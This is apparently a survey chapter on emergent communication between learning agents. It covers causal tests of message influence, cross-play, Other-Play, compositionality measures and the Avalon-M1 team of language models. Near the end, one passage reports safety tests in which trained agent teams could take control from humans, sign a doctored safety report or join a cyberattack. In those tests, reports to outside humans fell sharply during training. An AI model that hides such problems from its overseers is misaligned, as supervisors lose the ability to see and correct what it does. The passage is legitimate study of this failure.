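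Changing what the sender knows is a stricter test than changing the message. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) swaps a fact in one agent's private table, leaves the receiving agent's context unchanged, and checks whether the final answer changes to match the new fact. In a warehouse task, for example, an experimenter could tell the sender that aisle 3 is blocked instead of aisle 2 and see whether the receiver avoids aisle 3.

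The measured effect of a message depends on when the experimenter intervenes. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) forced a mismatch between two agents and then replaced the message that followed. At the first step tested, the real message made the receiver 25 points more accurate about its partner's state than a substitute did. One step later, the advantage was 8 points. A test that measures only the receiver's next action can also miss a message that changes its route ten steps later.

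Unnatural messages can also make a test misleading, because a symbol the sender never uses may produce a response that never occurs in normal play. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) starts from states in which the sender emits a given symbol, replaces it with a shuffled one, and compares the effect with chance. It also requires several checks before any causal claim, including whether messages vary and whether the information could have travelled by another route. Passing all of these checks doesn't establish that a person could interpret the symbol.

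### Step 4: retrain with random messages

Intervening on a trained team measures what that team relies on, but not how well a retrained team would do, as *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) notes about its own shuffling test. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) notes a similar limit. Its agents act without the communication channel, but its world model still trains with full communication, so the comparison doesn't test training without a channel.

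Retraining with random messages keeps the extra inputs, weights and noise but removes the content. If the new team earns as much as the original, the content added nothing that the agents couldn't get some other way. Lowe and colleagues' agents earned almost the same reward when trained with scrambled messages as the original agents did, 1.42 against 1.43.

The random symbols must be drawn separately for each receiver. If two agents see the same symbol, they can use it as a shared coin toss, as in the example of two robots choosing an aisle, and the control becomes too strong. The control can also be too weak, because agents have to learn to ignore the noise. Comparing it with the silent control shows whether the noise hurt performance.

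### Step 5: pair agents from separate runs

Cross-play pairs agents that trained in separate runs. For runs A and B, the experimenter tests A's sender with B's receiver, then B's sender with A's receiver, and averages the two scores. The gap between this average and the self-play score, which agents get with their training partners, shows how much the team depends on private conventions.

A large gap doesn't mean that the agents fail to communicate, since even perfect codes for the four-door task average only 25% when agents from different runs are paired. Of the 24 ways in which the second code can relate to the first, 9 agree on no door, 8 on one, 6 on two and 1 on all four. Scores for single pairs therefore range from 0% to 100%, and the average over a handful of runs can be very misleading.

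Chauhan and Bera tested all 600 ordered pairs from 25 runs of the drone task. Success fell from 98% with training partners to 14% with partners from other runs, which is worse than the hand-written controller that had no communication channel. Relabelling the symbols to make the codes match as well as possible closed at most a quarter of the gap, so the codes differed in more than the names of their symbols.

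Cross-play may also fail because the agents are incompetent or follow different conventions for moving. One group may understand another better than it is understood in return, so *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026) scores each direction separately. Its agents communicate by drawing, and larger groups developed sketches that strangers understood better, apparently because the sketches looked more like what they depicted.

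Most researchers vary only the random seed between runs, though real teams would also differ in their code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They trained 22 versions of one method with different implementation details, discarded 11 that did poorly even with their own partners, and paired agents from the rest. Agents scored 4.89 with partners they had not trained with from the same version, and 4.85 with partners from another version. This supports the usual practice, but only for one game and one learning method.

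### Other-Play and zero-shot coordination

Zero-shot coordination means that agents work together at their first meeting, when their designers have agreed on a learning method but not on any conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two agents each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1, but agents that train this way separately match only one time in nine when paired, for an average reward of 0.11. Agents meeting for the first time do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

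Other-Play finds such choices by preventing training partners from relying on arbitrary labels. The designer lists the symmetries of the task, which are the relabellings that leave it unchanged. In each episode, every agent sees the task under its own random relabelling φ, so that training maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the expected return and π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies. A convention such as "pull lever 3" now fails in training, because lever 3 is a different lever for the partner.

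Other-Play was tested on Hanabi, which has a maximum score of 25 and where swapping the colours does not change the game. Each score is an average over 12 models.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus predicting whether cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
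| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with each bot, averaging 15.75 with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a strong self-play bot. Some private conventions survived, however. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and relabelling the colours doesn't disrupt this convention.

Other-Play can't create a shared code when nothing distinguishes the options. In the four-door task, if the doors and symbols are all interchangeable, random relabelling keeps the pair at 25%, and no method does better for strangers. The designer has to add a difference, for example by making door 1 open most often and door 4 least often, and giving each symbol a slightly larger penalty than the one before. There is then a single best code, in which doors that open more often get symbols with smaller penalties.

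The designer also has to know the symmetries, and finding them is computationally hard. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training a sequence of agents, each learning to respond to the one before it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues had tried a similar method and reported scores of about 2 when agents played with partners they had not trained with. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and got results competitive with other methods.

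### Signals carried by movement

Testing the communication channel can't detect what agents learn from one another's positions, which *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) calls implicit signals. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these signals are ambiguous because the receiver must tell a deliberate signal from an ordinary move. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) reduces this ambiguity by building a code from "scouting" actions, which either have no effect on the environment or all have the same effect.

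Chauhan and Bera show how much a physical link can matter. In each of their three tasks, one agent saw a hidden variable with four possible values and its partner had to act on it. They compared silence, a learned 2-bit channel and a hand-written 2-bit code, using 25 runs for each.

| Task | Silent | Learned code | Hand-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and vehicle, no physical contact | 0% | 98% | 100% |
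| Two arms holding a bar that one of them can't observe | 49% | 56% | 94% |
| Two humanoids fixed to the same object | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The humanoids didn't need a channel, because each could feel through the object what its partner was doing. With the arms, the bar's position would have revealed the partner's intentions, so Chauhan and Bera removed that position from one arm's observations. Messages then became useful, but results with the learned code were statistically indistinguishable from results with no messages. When Chauhan and Bera started training with a receiver that already understood the hand-written code, success with the learned channel rose to 86%, so the agents could use a code but had trouble finding one.

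To test whether warehouse robots signal through movement, an experimenter can change where the receiving robot sees its teammate without moving the teammate. This may create impossible scenes, such as a robot inside a shelf, so retraining the team with teammates hidden from view is safer. If performance then falls, the cause may be collisions rather than lost signals.

### Influence in a team of n agents

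With n agents, the single score becomes an n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the causal influence of agent i's messages on agent j's actions. A row of zeros means that no agent responds to that sender, and a column of zeros means that the receiver ignores everyone. For ten robots, the matrix has 90 entries off the diagonal. Each change to one sender's message can be used to measure the effect on all nine receivers, so with four symbols each situation needs only 30 altered messages, three for each sender.

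The matrix misses the influence of redundant messages. If two robots both report a blocked aisle, changing either report alone may have no effect because the receiver still has the other. Changing both reveals their influence, but ten robots form 45 pairs and many more groups of three or more. Measuring long-term effects takes further computation. To reduce the computation, Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few likely messages and tracking only agents near the sender.

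Other matrices measure different relationships between agents. *MA-WAM* (2026) changes one agent's action in a learned model of the environment and records how much every other agent's predicted observation changes. This identifies agents that could signal through movement, but doesn't show that other agents respond. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) measures the mutual information between the internal states of each pair of agents, and warns that a high value may reflect a shared input, such as two robots watching the same traffic jam, rather than communication.

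### Newer measures of listening

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (July 2026), Zhang and Emu separated the effect of receiving any message from the effect of its content. They compared the sender's message with no message, a message about a different problem, and a message that the receiver generated for itself with the same amount of computation. They studied language models that pass each other internal activations instead of text, but the method applies to any channel.

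On school mathematics problems, turning on the channel changed a small model's accuracy by only −1.00 percentage points, which looks like no effect. It was the sum of two larger ones:

−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17

A message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and a message about the right problem recovered 5.17 of those points. On harder problems, the communication channel raised accuracy by 15 points, but 8.33 points of that gain remained when the message was about a different problem, so they can't have come from information about the problem at hand.

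The self-generated message tests whether a second agent is needed. On the school problems, it scored 2 points higher than the sender's message, a difference within the margin of error. These tests used only 60 to 100 problems per task for the small model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Under the original definition, a receiver counts as listening even if it responds to only one symbol out of four. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) therefore adds degrees of sensitivity, with a maximum that depends on the number of observations and symbols. In *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, Peters (2025) objects that CIC rewards following orders and doesn't measure an agent's ability to assess, reject or reinterpret a message. Peters plans to develop a new measure.

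The objection applies mainly to the average score. A robot that can see that an aisle is clear should ignore a message that the aisle is blocked, so its CIC should be 0 then. When it can't see the aisle, the same message should change its route. Reporting CIC separately for the two situations shows whether the robot weighs messages against what it sees, while the average makes a robot that does this well seem to respond too little to messages.

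## Measuring whether a learned code has structure

Once a designer knows that messages change what agents do, they may want to know how the messages are built. Suppose a robot reports which aisle has a problem and what the problem is. If it uses one symbol for the aisle and another for the problem, a teammate that has learned "aisle 3, spill" and "aisle 7, blocked" can probably understand "aisle 3, blocked" immediately. Researchers call such a code compositional. In a holistic code, each combination has its own unrelated message, and the teammate must learn each one separately.

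Stable parts might also make a code easier for new robots to learn and for people to read. Chen and colleagues point out that learned messages are often hard to interpret, verify or reuse with other agents.

### Topographic similarity

Suppose a sender describes objects that are red or blue, and circles or squares, with two letters.

| Code | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
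| A | aa | ab | ba | bb |
| B | aa | bb | ba | ab |
| C | ac | da | cb | bd |

All three codes give every object its own message, so a receiver that knows the code always succeeds. In Code A, the first letter gives the colour and the second the shape. In Code C, the letters a, b, c and d mean red, blue, circle and square, but their order varies.

Topographic similarity, or topsim, measures whether similar meanings get similar messages. The distance between two objects is the number of attributes in which they differ. The distance between two messages is the fewest letter insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one into the other. Topsim is the rank correlation between the two distances over all pairs of objects.

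| Pair | Objects | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The distances between Code A's messages exactly match those between the objects, so its topsim is 1. Code B's topsim is −0.5. A perfect score is weak evidence of structure with so few objects, because 8 of the 24 ways to assign Code A's messages to the objects score 1, and the other 16 score −0.5.

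Topsim doesn't require the researcher to know which part of a message carries which attribute, but it misses structure that doesn't show up in these distances. In Code C, every pair of messages is two edits apart, so the correlation is undefined. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) notes that synonyms and free word order can lower topsim, although human languages have both. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a compositional code, though a high score suggests one.

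Topsim also varies between flawless codes. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) calculated it for two. One gave each letter of an object its own block of bits and scored 0.497. The other treated the whole object as a single number and scored 0.183. In the second code, an object with the base-six digits 3, 5, 4 is the number 142, or 10001110 in binary. Changing the last digit to 5 changes one bit, but changing the first digit to 2 changes four. The paper therefore reports a learned code's topsim as a fraction of the flawless code's.

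### Disentanglement

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, introduced two measures that look for particular kinds of structure. Positional disentanglement (posdis) measures how far each position in a message is about a single attribute:

posdis = average over positions j of [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the symbol at position j, I is mutual information, H is entropy, and a₁ and a₂ are the attributes about which the symbol carries the most and second most information. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) uses the same formula but replaces the symbol at each position with the count of each symbol in the message, so order doesn't matter.

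In Code B, the second letter gives the shape, so the second position scores 1. The first letter alone gives neither colour nor shape, so the first position scores 0. Posdis is the average of the two, 0.5. For bosdis, the four messages contain 2, 0, 1 and 1 a's. This count has an entropy of 1.5 bits and carries 1 bit about colour and 0.5 bits about shape, so a scores (1 − 0.5)/1.5 = 0.33. The count of b's gives the same score, so bosdis is 0.33.

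| Code | Topsim | Posdis | Bosdis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| C | undefined | 0 | 1 |

Posdis reliably detects codes like A and misses codes like C, while bosdis does the reverse. Neither works well when one part carries two meanings, such as the English verb ending "-s", which marks both person and number. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) therefore measures this fusion separately.

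Published scores may also differ because papers use different formulas. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) divides by the largest mutual information instead of the entropy, but still calls the score PosDis. For a position with an entropy of 2 bits that carries 0.5 bits about colour and 0.1 about shape, the original formula gives 0.2 and the newer one gives 0.8.

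### Tree reconstruction error

Tree reconstruction error (TRE), which Jacob Andreas introduced in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (2019), measures how well a code can be rebuilt from its parts:

1. Write each message as a list of numbers. With a as 0 and b as 1, the message ab becomes (0, 1).
2. Choose a rule for combining parts, such as addition.
3. Find the numbers for red, blue, circle and square whose combinations come closest to the real messages.
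4. Average the remaining distances. A score of 0 is perfect.

Code A scores 0, with red and circle both at (0, 0), blue at (1, 0) and square at (0, 1). Code B scores 0.5, because no choice of colour and shape numbers adds up to all its first letters.

The score depends on the combining rule. If 1 + 1 counts as 0, Code B also scores 0, with blue at (1, 0) and square at (1, 1). TRE's strength is that a researcher can choose a rule to test for any kind of structure, including nested meanings. The main weakness is that the researcher has to supply both the rule and the breakdown of each meaning. If the algorithm can learn any rule, it can memorise any code, so every code scores 0.

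### Codes that generalise without a high score

Testing agents on combinations of attributes held out of training directly measures whether their code covers new cases. Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of agents on objects with two to four attributes. The receiver had to name every attribute from the message alone. They trained the agents on 90% of the possible combinations and tested them on the rest.

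Generalisation depended mainly on the variety of the training objects. With two attributes of ten values each, the agents got none of the new combinations right, but with 100 values each they got 92.7% right. The researchers then drew the same number of objects, 10,000, from larger sets of values. Accuracy fell to 66.7% with 140 values per attribute and 22.8% with 200, because each value appeared with a smaller share of the other attribute's values.

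Spare channel capacity did no harm. In the larger worlds, agents needed on average about six times as many possible messages as objects to learn a code at all. The earlier advice to start with a small vocabulary came from a world of 64 objects, and following it in a larger world could stop agents from learning a code.

The researchers then compared accuracy on new combinations with topsim, posdis and bosdis in 141 settings. Accuracy correlated significantly with any of the measures in only four settings, which is about what chance would produce. But most settings had ten runs at most, and with ten runs only a correlation of about 0.8 or more is significant at the 1% level they used, so this is limited evidence that the measures and accuracy are unrelated. Stronger evidence comes from one setting with many runs, where codes that handled over 98% of new combinations had posdis scores from 0.02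 to 0.72.

One of these codes used three positions for two attributes. The receiver could identify the first attribute 89% of the time from the third position alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second position alone. The first position was almost useless alone but resolved the remaining ambiguity. The code had a posdis of 0.70 and near-perfect accuracy.

A high posdis still usually meant that a code worked on new combinations. Among all codes with a posdis above 0.5, 90% got more than 80% of new combinations right. The figure was 50% for bosdis and 11% for topsim.

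Later work has not settled the matter. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) reports that non-compositional codes generalise as well as compositional ones in some tasks, but that compositionality appears essential under stricter tests. The paper also shows that held-out combinations are a fairly mild test. Agents trained on images of one object lost accuracy when the images held two, because a message such as "red square" no longer identified the image. Tests of a warehouse team should therefore also include cases more complex than those in training, such as two blocked aisles at once.

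### How fast a newcomer learns

To test whether new agents can easily learn a code, a researcher can freeze the sender and train a new receiver from scratch. Chaabouni and colleagues did this with senders whose original partners had understood at least 80% of new combinations. New receivers learned codes with higher posdis faster. The correlation between posdis and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original design, 0.71 for smaller ones and 0.35 for a different type of network. New receivers also handled new combinations better when posdis was higher.

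In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020), Kharitonov and Baroni tested hand-built codes and reached the opposite conclusion. Because the results conflict, it is safer to measure learning speed directly than to infer it from posdis. Randomly reassigning the same messages to meanings gives a useful baseline, because it keeps the symbols but destroys any structure.

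### Finding the parts

A score doesn't show what the messages mean. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) introduced CSAR, an algorithm that splits messages into meaningful units. It compares every sequence of neighbouring symbols with every combination of meanings, picks the pair with the highest mutual information, removes that pair from the messages, and repeats.

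In Code C, CSAR would pair a with red, since each occurs exactly when the other does (1 bit), and then find the other three units. CSAR ignores position, so it would probably miss the structure of Code A. There, the letter a carries only 0.31 bits about red, while the whole message aa carries 0.81 bits about "red circle", so CSAR would treat each message as a single unit.

CSAR recovered the units of artificial languages much better than the alternatives when those units were known in advance. Boldt and Mortensen also applied it to five codes that agents had learned. The units averaged between 1.5 and 3.1 symbols, so it isn't safe to treat each symbol as a word. In one code, for example, the sequence 3, 6 meant "not grey". Most units had a single meaning, even in a code with a topsim of 0.04. That code had many synonyms, equivalent to about eight equally common forms per meaning, which may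 explain its low topsim.

Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) looks for fixed positions instead. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, describe four steps:

1. Group the messages by the value of one attribute, such as all messages about red objects.
2. Find the positions that hold the same symbol throughout a group.
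3. If several positions vary together, treat them as one pattern.
4. Discard positions that hold the same symbol in every group.

ASRD would find all four rules in Code A, only the two shape rules in Code B, and none in Code C. It therefore complements CSAR. But ASRD finds a rule only when a position is constant throughout a group, so a few exceptions can hide one. To limit this, Vanderplaetse and colleagues dropped the rarest messages for each combination in one of their datasets.

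That dataset consisted of drawings of two shapes, and the agents identified the right drawing in 24% to 36% of rounds, depending on how they processed the images. ASRD found 6 to 10 rules per sender. In the group with the lowest accuracy, seven message positions never changed, and the other three showed facts such as whether both shapes were filled. ASRD found no sign that the messages described where the shapes were relative to each other, which probably explains some of the errors.

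On photographs, accuracy was 94% to 95% and ASRD found 12 to 25 rules, but this did not indicate more structure. In one sender's code, for example, a whole sequence of symbols stood for "skateboarding". The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of structure, and the rules themselves are more useful.

### Message length and resemblance to human language

In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. None of the measures above captures this pattern. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained agents to communicate about 1,000 inputs, some far more common than others, with messages of up to 30 symbols. The agents used the longest messages for the most common inputs.

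| Code, with an alphabet of about 40 symbols | Average length, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 2.3 |
| English words | 3.7 |
| Agents with a length penalty | 7.2 |
| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Agents without a penalty | 29.4 |

Untrained listeners could tell long messages apart more easily, and the reward did not encourage speakers to be brief. Penalizing each symbol made messages for common inputs shorter, but fewer runs succeeded, and training failed if the penalty was too large. *LazImpa* (2020) obtained an efficient code by pairing a speaker that avoids long messages with a listener that tries to guess early. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) treats this result as evidence that the missing pattern, shorter messages for common inputs, returns when agents have human-like biases.

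*XferBench* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) measures more broadly how closely a learned code resembles human language. Boldt and Mortensen trained a small language model on 15 million symbols of a learned code, then reset the layers that represent individual words. They trained copies of the model on a little text in each of ten human languages and measured how well the copies predicted new text. Models first trained on another human language did best, followed by those first trained on a learned code, those with no earlier training, and those first trained on random symbols.

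In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025), the same researchers tuned a simple signalling game for XferBench. The resulting codes beat all earlier learned codes and Hindi, but not the other human languages tested. The best codes used about 1,000 different symbols, whereas most earlier experiments allowed 70 or fewer.

XferBench uses only the messages, not what they refer to. Codes A and B contain the same four messages, so if all the objects are equally common, XferBench can't distinguish the two codes.

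### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code cover new cases? | Success on held-out combinations | Success on familiar and more complex cases |
| Can a new agent learn it quickly? | Training time with the sender frozen | The same messages assigned at random |
| Does each position carry one attribute? | Posdis | A flawless code in the same channel |
| Does each symbol keep its meaning in any order? | Bosdis | A flawless code in the same channel |
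| Do similar meanings get similar messages? | Topsim | A flawless code in the same channel |
| Does the code follow a rule the designer has in mind? | TRE with that rule | The same messages assigned at random |
| What do the parts mean? | ASRD for fixed positions, CSAR for free order | The receiver's response when one part changes |
| Does the code waste bandwidth? | Average message length | The shortest possible code |
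| Do the messages resemble human text? | XferBench | Random symbols and no earlier training |

It also helps to run a measure on data known to have no structure. *CtD* (2026) compared five measures of compositionality, and one gave scores of 0.95 and 1.0 on a dataset that wasn't compositional.

No single score can measure how language-like a code is, because the properties of language can conflict. If all combinations of attributes are equally common, a perfectly compositional code produces messages that look like random symbols, and Boldt and Mortensen point out that such a code could do very badly on XferBench. English would not get a perfect posdis score, because it has synonyms and irregular forms. For warehouse robots, success on new cases and learning speed matter more than resemblance to English. If people have to read the messages, a list of what the parts mean is more useful than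 any of the scores.

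## Teams of language models

A team of language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, can discuss a task in English from the first message. Unlike the agents in the last few sections, they don't have to invent a code before they can communicate, so they don't have to escape a babbling equilibrium. For example, one agent can propose "send A if door 1 is open", and the other can agree.

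Their action space is also enormous. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens, whereas ten warehouse robots have 9,765,625 joint actions. The network handles this by choosing one token at a time, and its earlier training on human text makes most nonsense improbable. The designer still has to choose how to train the team and monitor whether its language stays readable once training with reward begins to change it.

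### One reward for nine agents

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model with 120 billion parameters to work as a small organisation. The work comes from the company General Reasoning and appeared in November 2026. One training episode goes as follows:

1. A lead agent, which they call the CEO, reads the task, plans a team and hires up to eight specialists, writing a role description for each.
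2. The agents work at the same time. They share files and a message board with topic channels, and they can send one another direct messages.
3. The episode ends when the lead finishes, when the task itself ends, or when a time limit runs out.
4. The algorithm adds up every reward that any agent earned and compares the total with those of other attempts at the same task, in groups of 16. The result is the advantage, and every token that any agent wrote gets the same one.

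All nine agents run on the same weights, so this is parameter sharing, with a role description instead of a one-hot identity. Suppose the 16 teams in a group average 0.40 and one of them scores 0.55. Training then raises the probability of everything that team's agents wrote, including the messages of a specialist who contributed nothing. Useless habits should appear about as often in bad teams as in good ones, so their effects cancel out over enough attempts, but the section on separate training explains why this takes many. Zarov and colleagues used 200 groups per update at first and up to 900 later, and they doubt that this method alone would scale to hundreds of agents.

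The time limit matters as much as the reward. Without it, one agent that worked for nine hours would get the same reward as nine agents that did the same work in one hour, so training would not favour messages or delegation. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during training, and in a typical update 35% to 50% of attempts reached it. However, the agents are willing to hire partly because the reward included a penalty for leaving places in the team unfilled.

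Every agent can also read the complete record of what any teammate has read and written. By Pynadath and Tambe's theorem, agents would do best to read it all if communication carried no penalty. But an agent can hold at most 131,072 tokens at once, while its eight teammates may together hold more than 900,000. So each agent chooses what to read, and sets each channel to deliver full posts, short previews or nothing.

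### What the team added

Training lasted 200 updates. Across 16 benchmarks held out of training, the average score rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. That average covers limits of zero, two, four and eight hires, so it includes the model working alone and doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork. With up to eight hires, the trained model scored 3.6 points higher than it did alone, averaged over all 16 benchmarks, and did better on 12 of them.

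The largest gains came on mathematical proofs and professional tasks. But a team of nine writes far more text than one agent, so Zarov and colleagues added two controls. In the first, one agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. In the second, eight agents attempted the task without communicating, and another copy of the model read their work and picked an answer.

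| Benchmark | One agent | Team, up to 8 hires | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Hard search questions (BrowseComp) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
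| Average of all 14 benchmarks with both controls | 52.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |

The most striking case is the proofs, where the team scored 39.0% and one ordinary agent scored 23.8%, but a single agent with as many tokens as the team reached 38.8%. On the 11 benchmarks where the team beat one ordinary agent, a single agent with the extra tokens achieved about four fifths of the team's pooled gain. Choosing those 11 favours the team, and over all 14 benchmarks the share is about nine tenths. The eight separate attempts averaged less than a point below the team.

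More hires didn't always help either. On the proofs, teams with up to four hires scored 45.2%, better than teams with eight. Coding did not improve with a full team. The SWE-Bench Pro score fell from 27.5% to 23.5%, but that is a difference of only two tasks out of 51.

The team's clearer advantage is speed. To exclude the effects of a busy computer cluster, Zarov and colleagues calculated how long each attempt would take if every agent wrote 50 tokens per second. If a lead writes 6,000 tokens of plans, two specialists then write 30,000 tokens each at the same time, and the lead finishes with 3,000, the attempt takes 2 + 10 + 1 = 13 minutes. One agent writing all 69,000 tokens would need 23 minutes.

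By this measure, the single agent with equal tokens took about three times as long as the team, for example 132 minutes per proof compared with 48. The eight separate attempts took about 1.8 times as long as the team because the selector had to wait for the slowest one. These calculated times assume enough hardware to run all the agents at full speed, so a company with a fixed number of processors would benefit less.

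On very short tasks, the overhead of hiring agents outweighs the benefit. In a test that limited the research phase of a task to 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes, the team did worse than one agent only at 3 minutes. On open-ended engineering problems that ran for up to 12 hours, teams with two or four hires overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours, but finished only 0.7 and 1.3 points ahead, respectively.

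Zarov and colleagues' experiment shows that flat credit can train a useful team. It doesn't show that training a team was the best use of the computation, because they did not use the same amount to train a comparable model only on single-agent attempts.

### Leads, reviewers and the cost of talking

Early in training, every specialist reported directly to the CEO. Later the CEO hired lead engineers more often, and in the environments where teams built software, they rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. The lead became the team's hub, with specialists reading its record 15 times as often as they read another specialist's.

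The lead engineer worked more as the main builder than as a manager. It made twice as many productive tool calls as the other specialists and used only 6.5% of its calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. The others mostly tested, reviewed and extended what it built. The share of opening plans that divided the software into components fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder and supporting testers and reviewers rose from 22% to 49%.

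A simple model shows why a hub helps. Let c be the fraction of an agent's time that one communication link takes up, and n the number of agents, including the CEO. The share of the team's time that goes on coordination is then

c(n − 1) if everyone talks to everyone

2c(n − 1)/n if messages follow a reporting tree

With one specialist, n is 2 and both formulas give c, which was measured at 12%. If c stayed at 12%, nine agents would spend 96% of their time coordinating in the first case and 21% in the tree. The measured share for a budget of eight specialists was 30%, much nearer to the tree. Counting the use of shared documents as ordinary work instead of coordination weakens the tree's advantage.

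Agents communicated more as training progressed, as well as in larger teams. Teams spent more computation on messages per hour of work, and the share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In one review, a critic refuted a teammate's lemma with a counterexample, and the team submitted a different proof that earned full marks. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% towards 60%.

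Some of this structure came from the designers, who gave the team a CEO and tools for reporting to it. Copies of a model can also organise themselves without such training. Zarov and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which a hundred copies of Claude Opus 5.5, given only messaging tools, settled into two tiers while working on formal proofs.

### Cooperation and reports to humans

A shared reward did not make agents more cooperative in general. In a stag hunt, eight agents each choose between a guaranteed payoff and a better one that they get only if at least six of them choose it. The share choosing the better option fell from 98% at update 50 to 56% at the end. In their written reasoning, the agents dwelt on the risk that others would not join in, much as independent learners in the climbing game settle on the safe row. In a game about contributing to a common pool, at update 50 agents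 gave about half of what they had. They gave 81% at update 100, 31% at update 150 and about half at the end. When they could punish those who gave little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

Zarov and colleagues then tested what the teams do when something is wrong. In one scenario, the agents could take control away from a human committee. In another, managers asked engineers to sign a doctored safety report, and in the third, other agents pressed the agents to join a cyberattack. None took control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of engineers refused to sign at every stage of training. However, whether the agents told a person outside the team changed during training.

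| Scenario | Reported at update 50 | Lowest point | Reported at update 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | 100% of runs | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| Doctored safety report | 68% of engineers | 36% | 53% |
| Cyberattack | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% |

The agents mostly still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, some agent considered alerting the human evaluators in 97% to 100% of runs until update 180, though this fell to 70% at the end. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reports disappeared because training never rewarded an agent for contacting anyone outside the organisation, but their experiments don't isolate that cause. They also had no comparison model trained in the same way on single-agent tasks, so it's unclear whether the team reward is responsible or whether any long course of reinforcement learning on task scores would have the same effect. The 30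 runs per scenario at each stage are enough to establish the drop in reports in the first and third scenarios.

An agent that refuses to join an attack but says so only on the team's message board leaves the other agents free to continue, so its refusal is less useful to a supervisor than a report would be. Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding external reports. Until then, a supervisor would do better to read the board than to wait for an agent to report.

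### Training only the coordinator

According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 freeze the subagents and train only the agent that coordinates them, because they found joint training unstable and thought it too unclear which agent deserved credit.

Freezing the subagents removes two problems described in the section on separate training. The coordinator's environment stops changing, because its subagents no longer learn, and all the credit goes to one agent's decisions. If a coordinator splits a search into four parts and the team succeeds, training reinforces the split without having to work out which of the four searches mattered. The drawback is that the subagents can't learn to be better teammates. For example, they won't start asking the coordinator for missing files or reviewing one another's work if they don't already. K2.5 can use up to a hundred subagents.

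Some intermediate methods calculate an advantage for each agent or estimate what the team would have scored without that agent, as COMA does for a single action. Another, which DeepSeek used to train its V4.1-Flash model, adds a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for slowness to the team's reward. No experiment has yet compared these choices on the same model and tasks, so Avalon-M1's success is evidence that flat credit can work, but not that freezing was a mistake.

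### When a team learns from fewer examples

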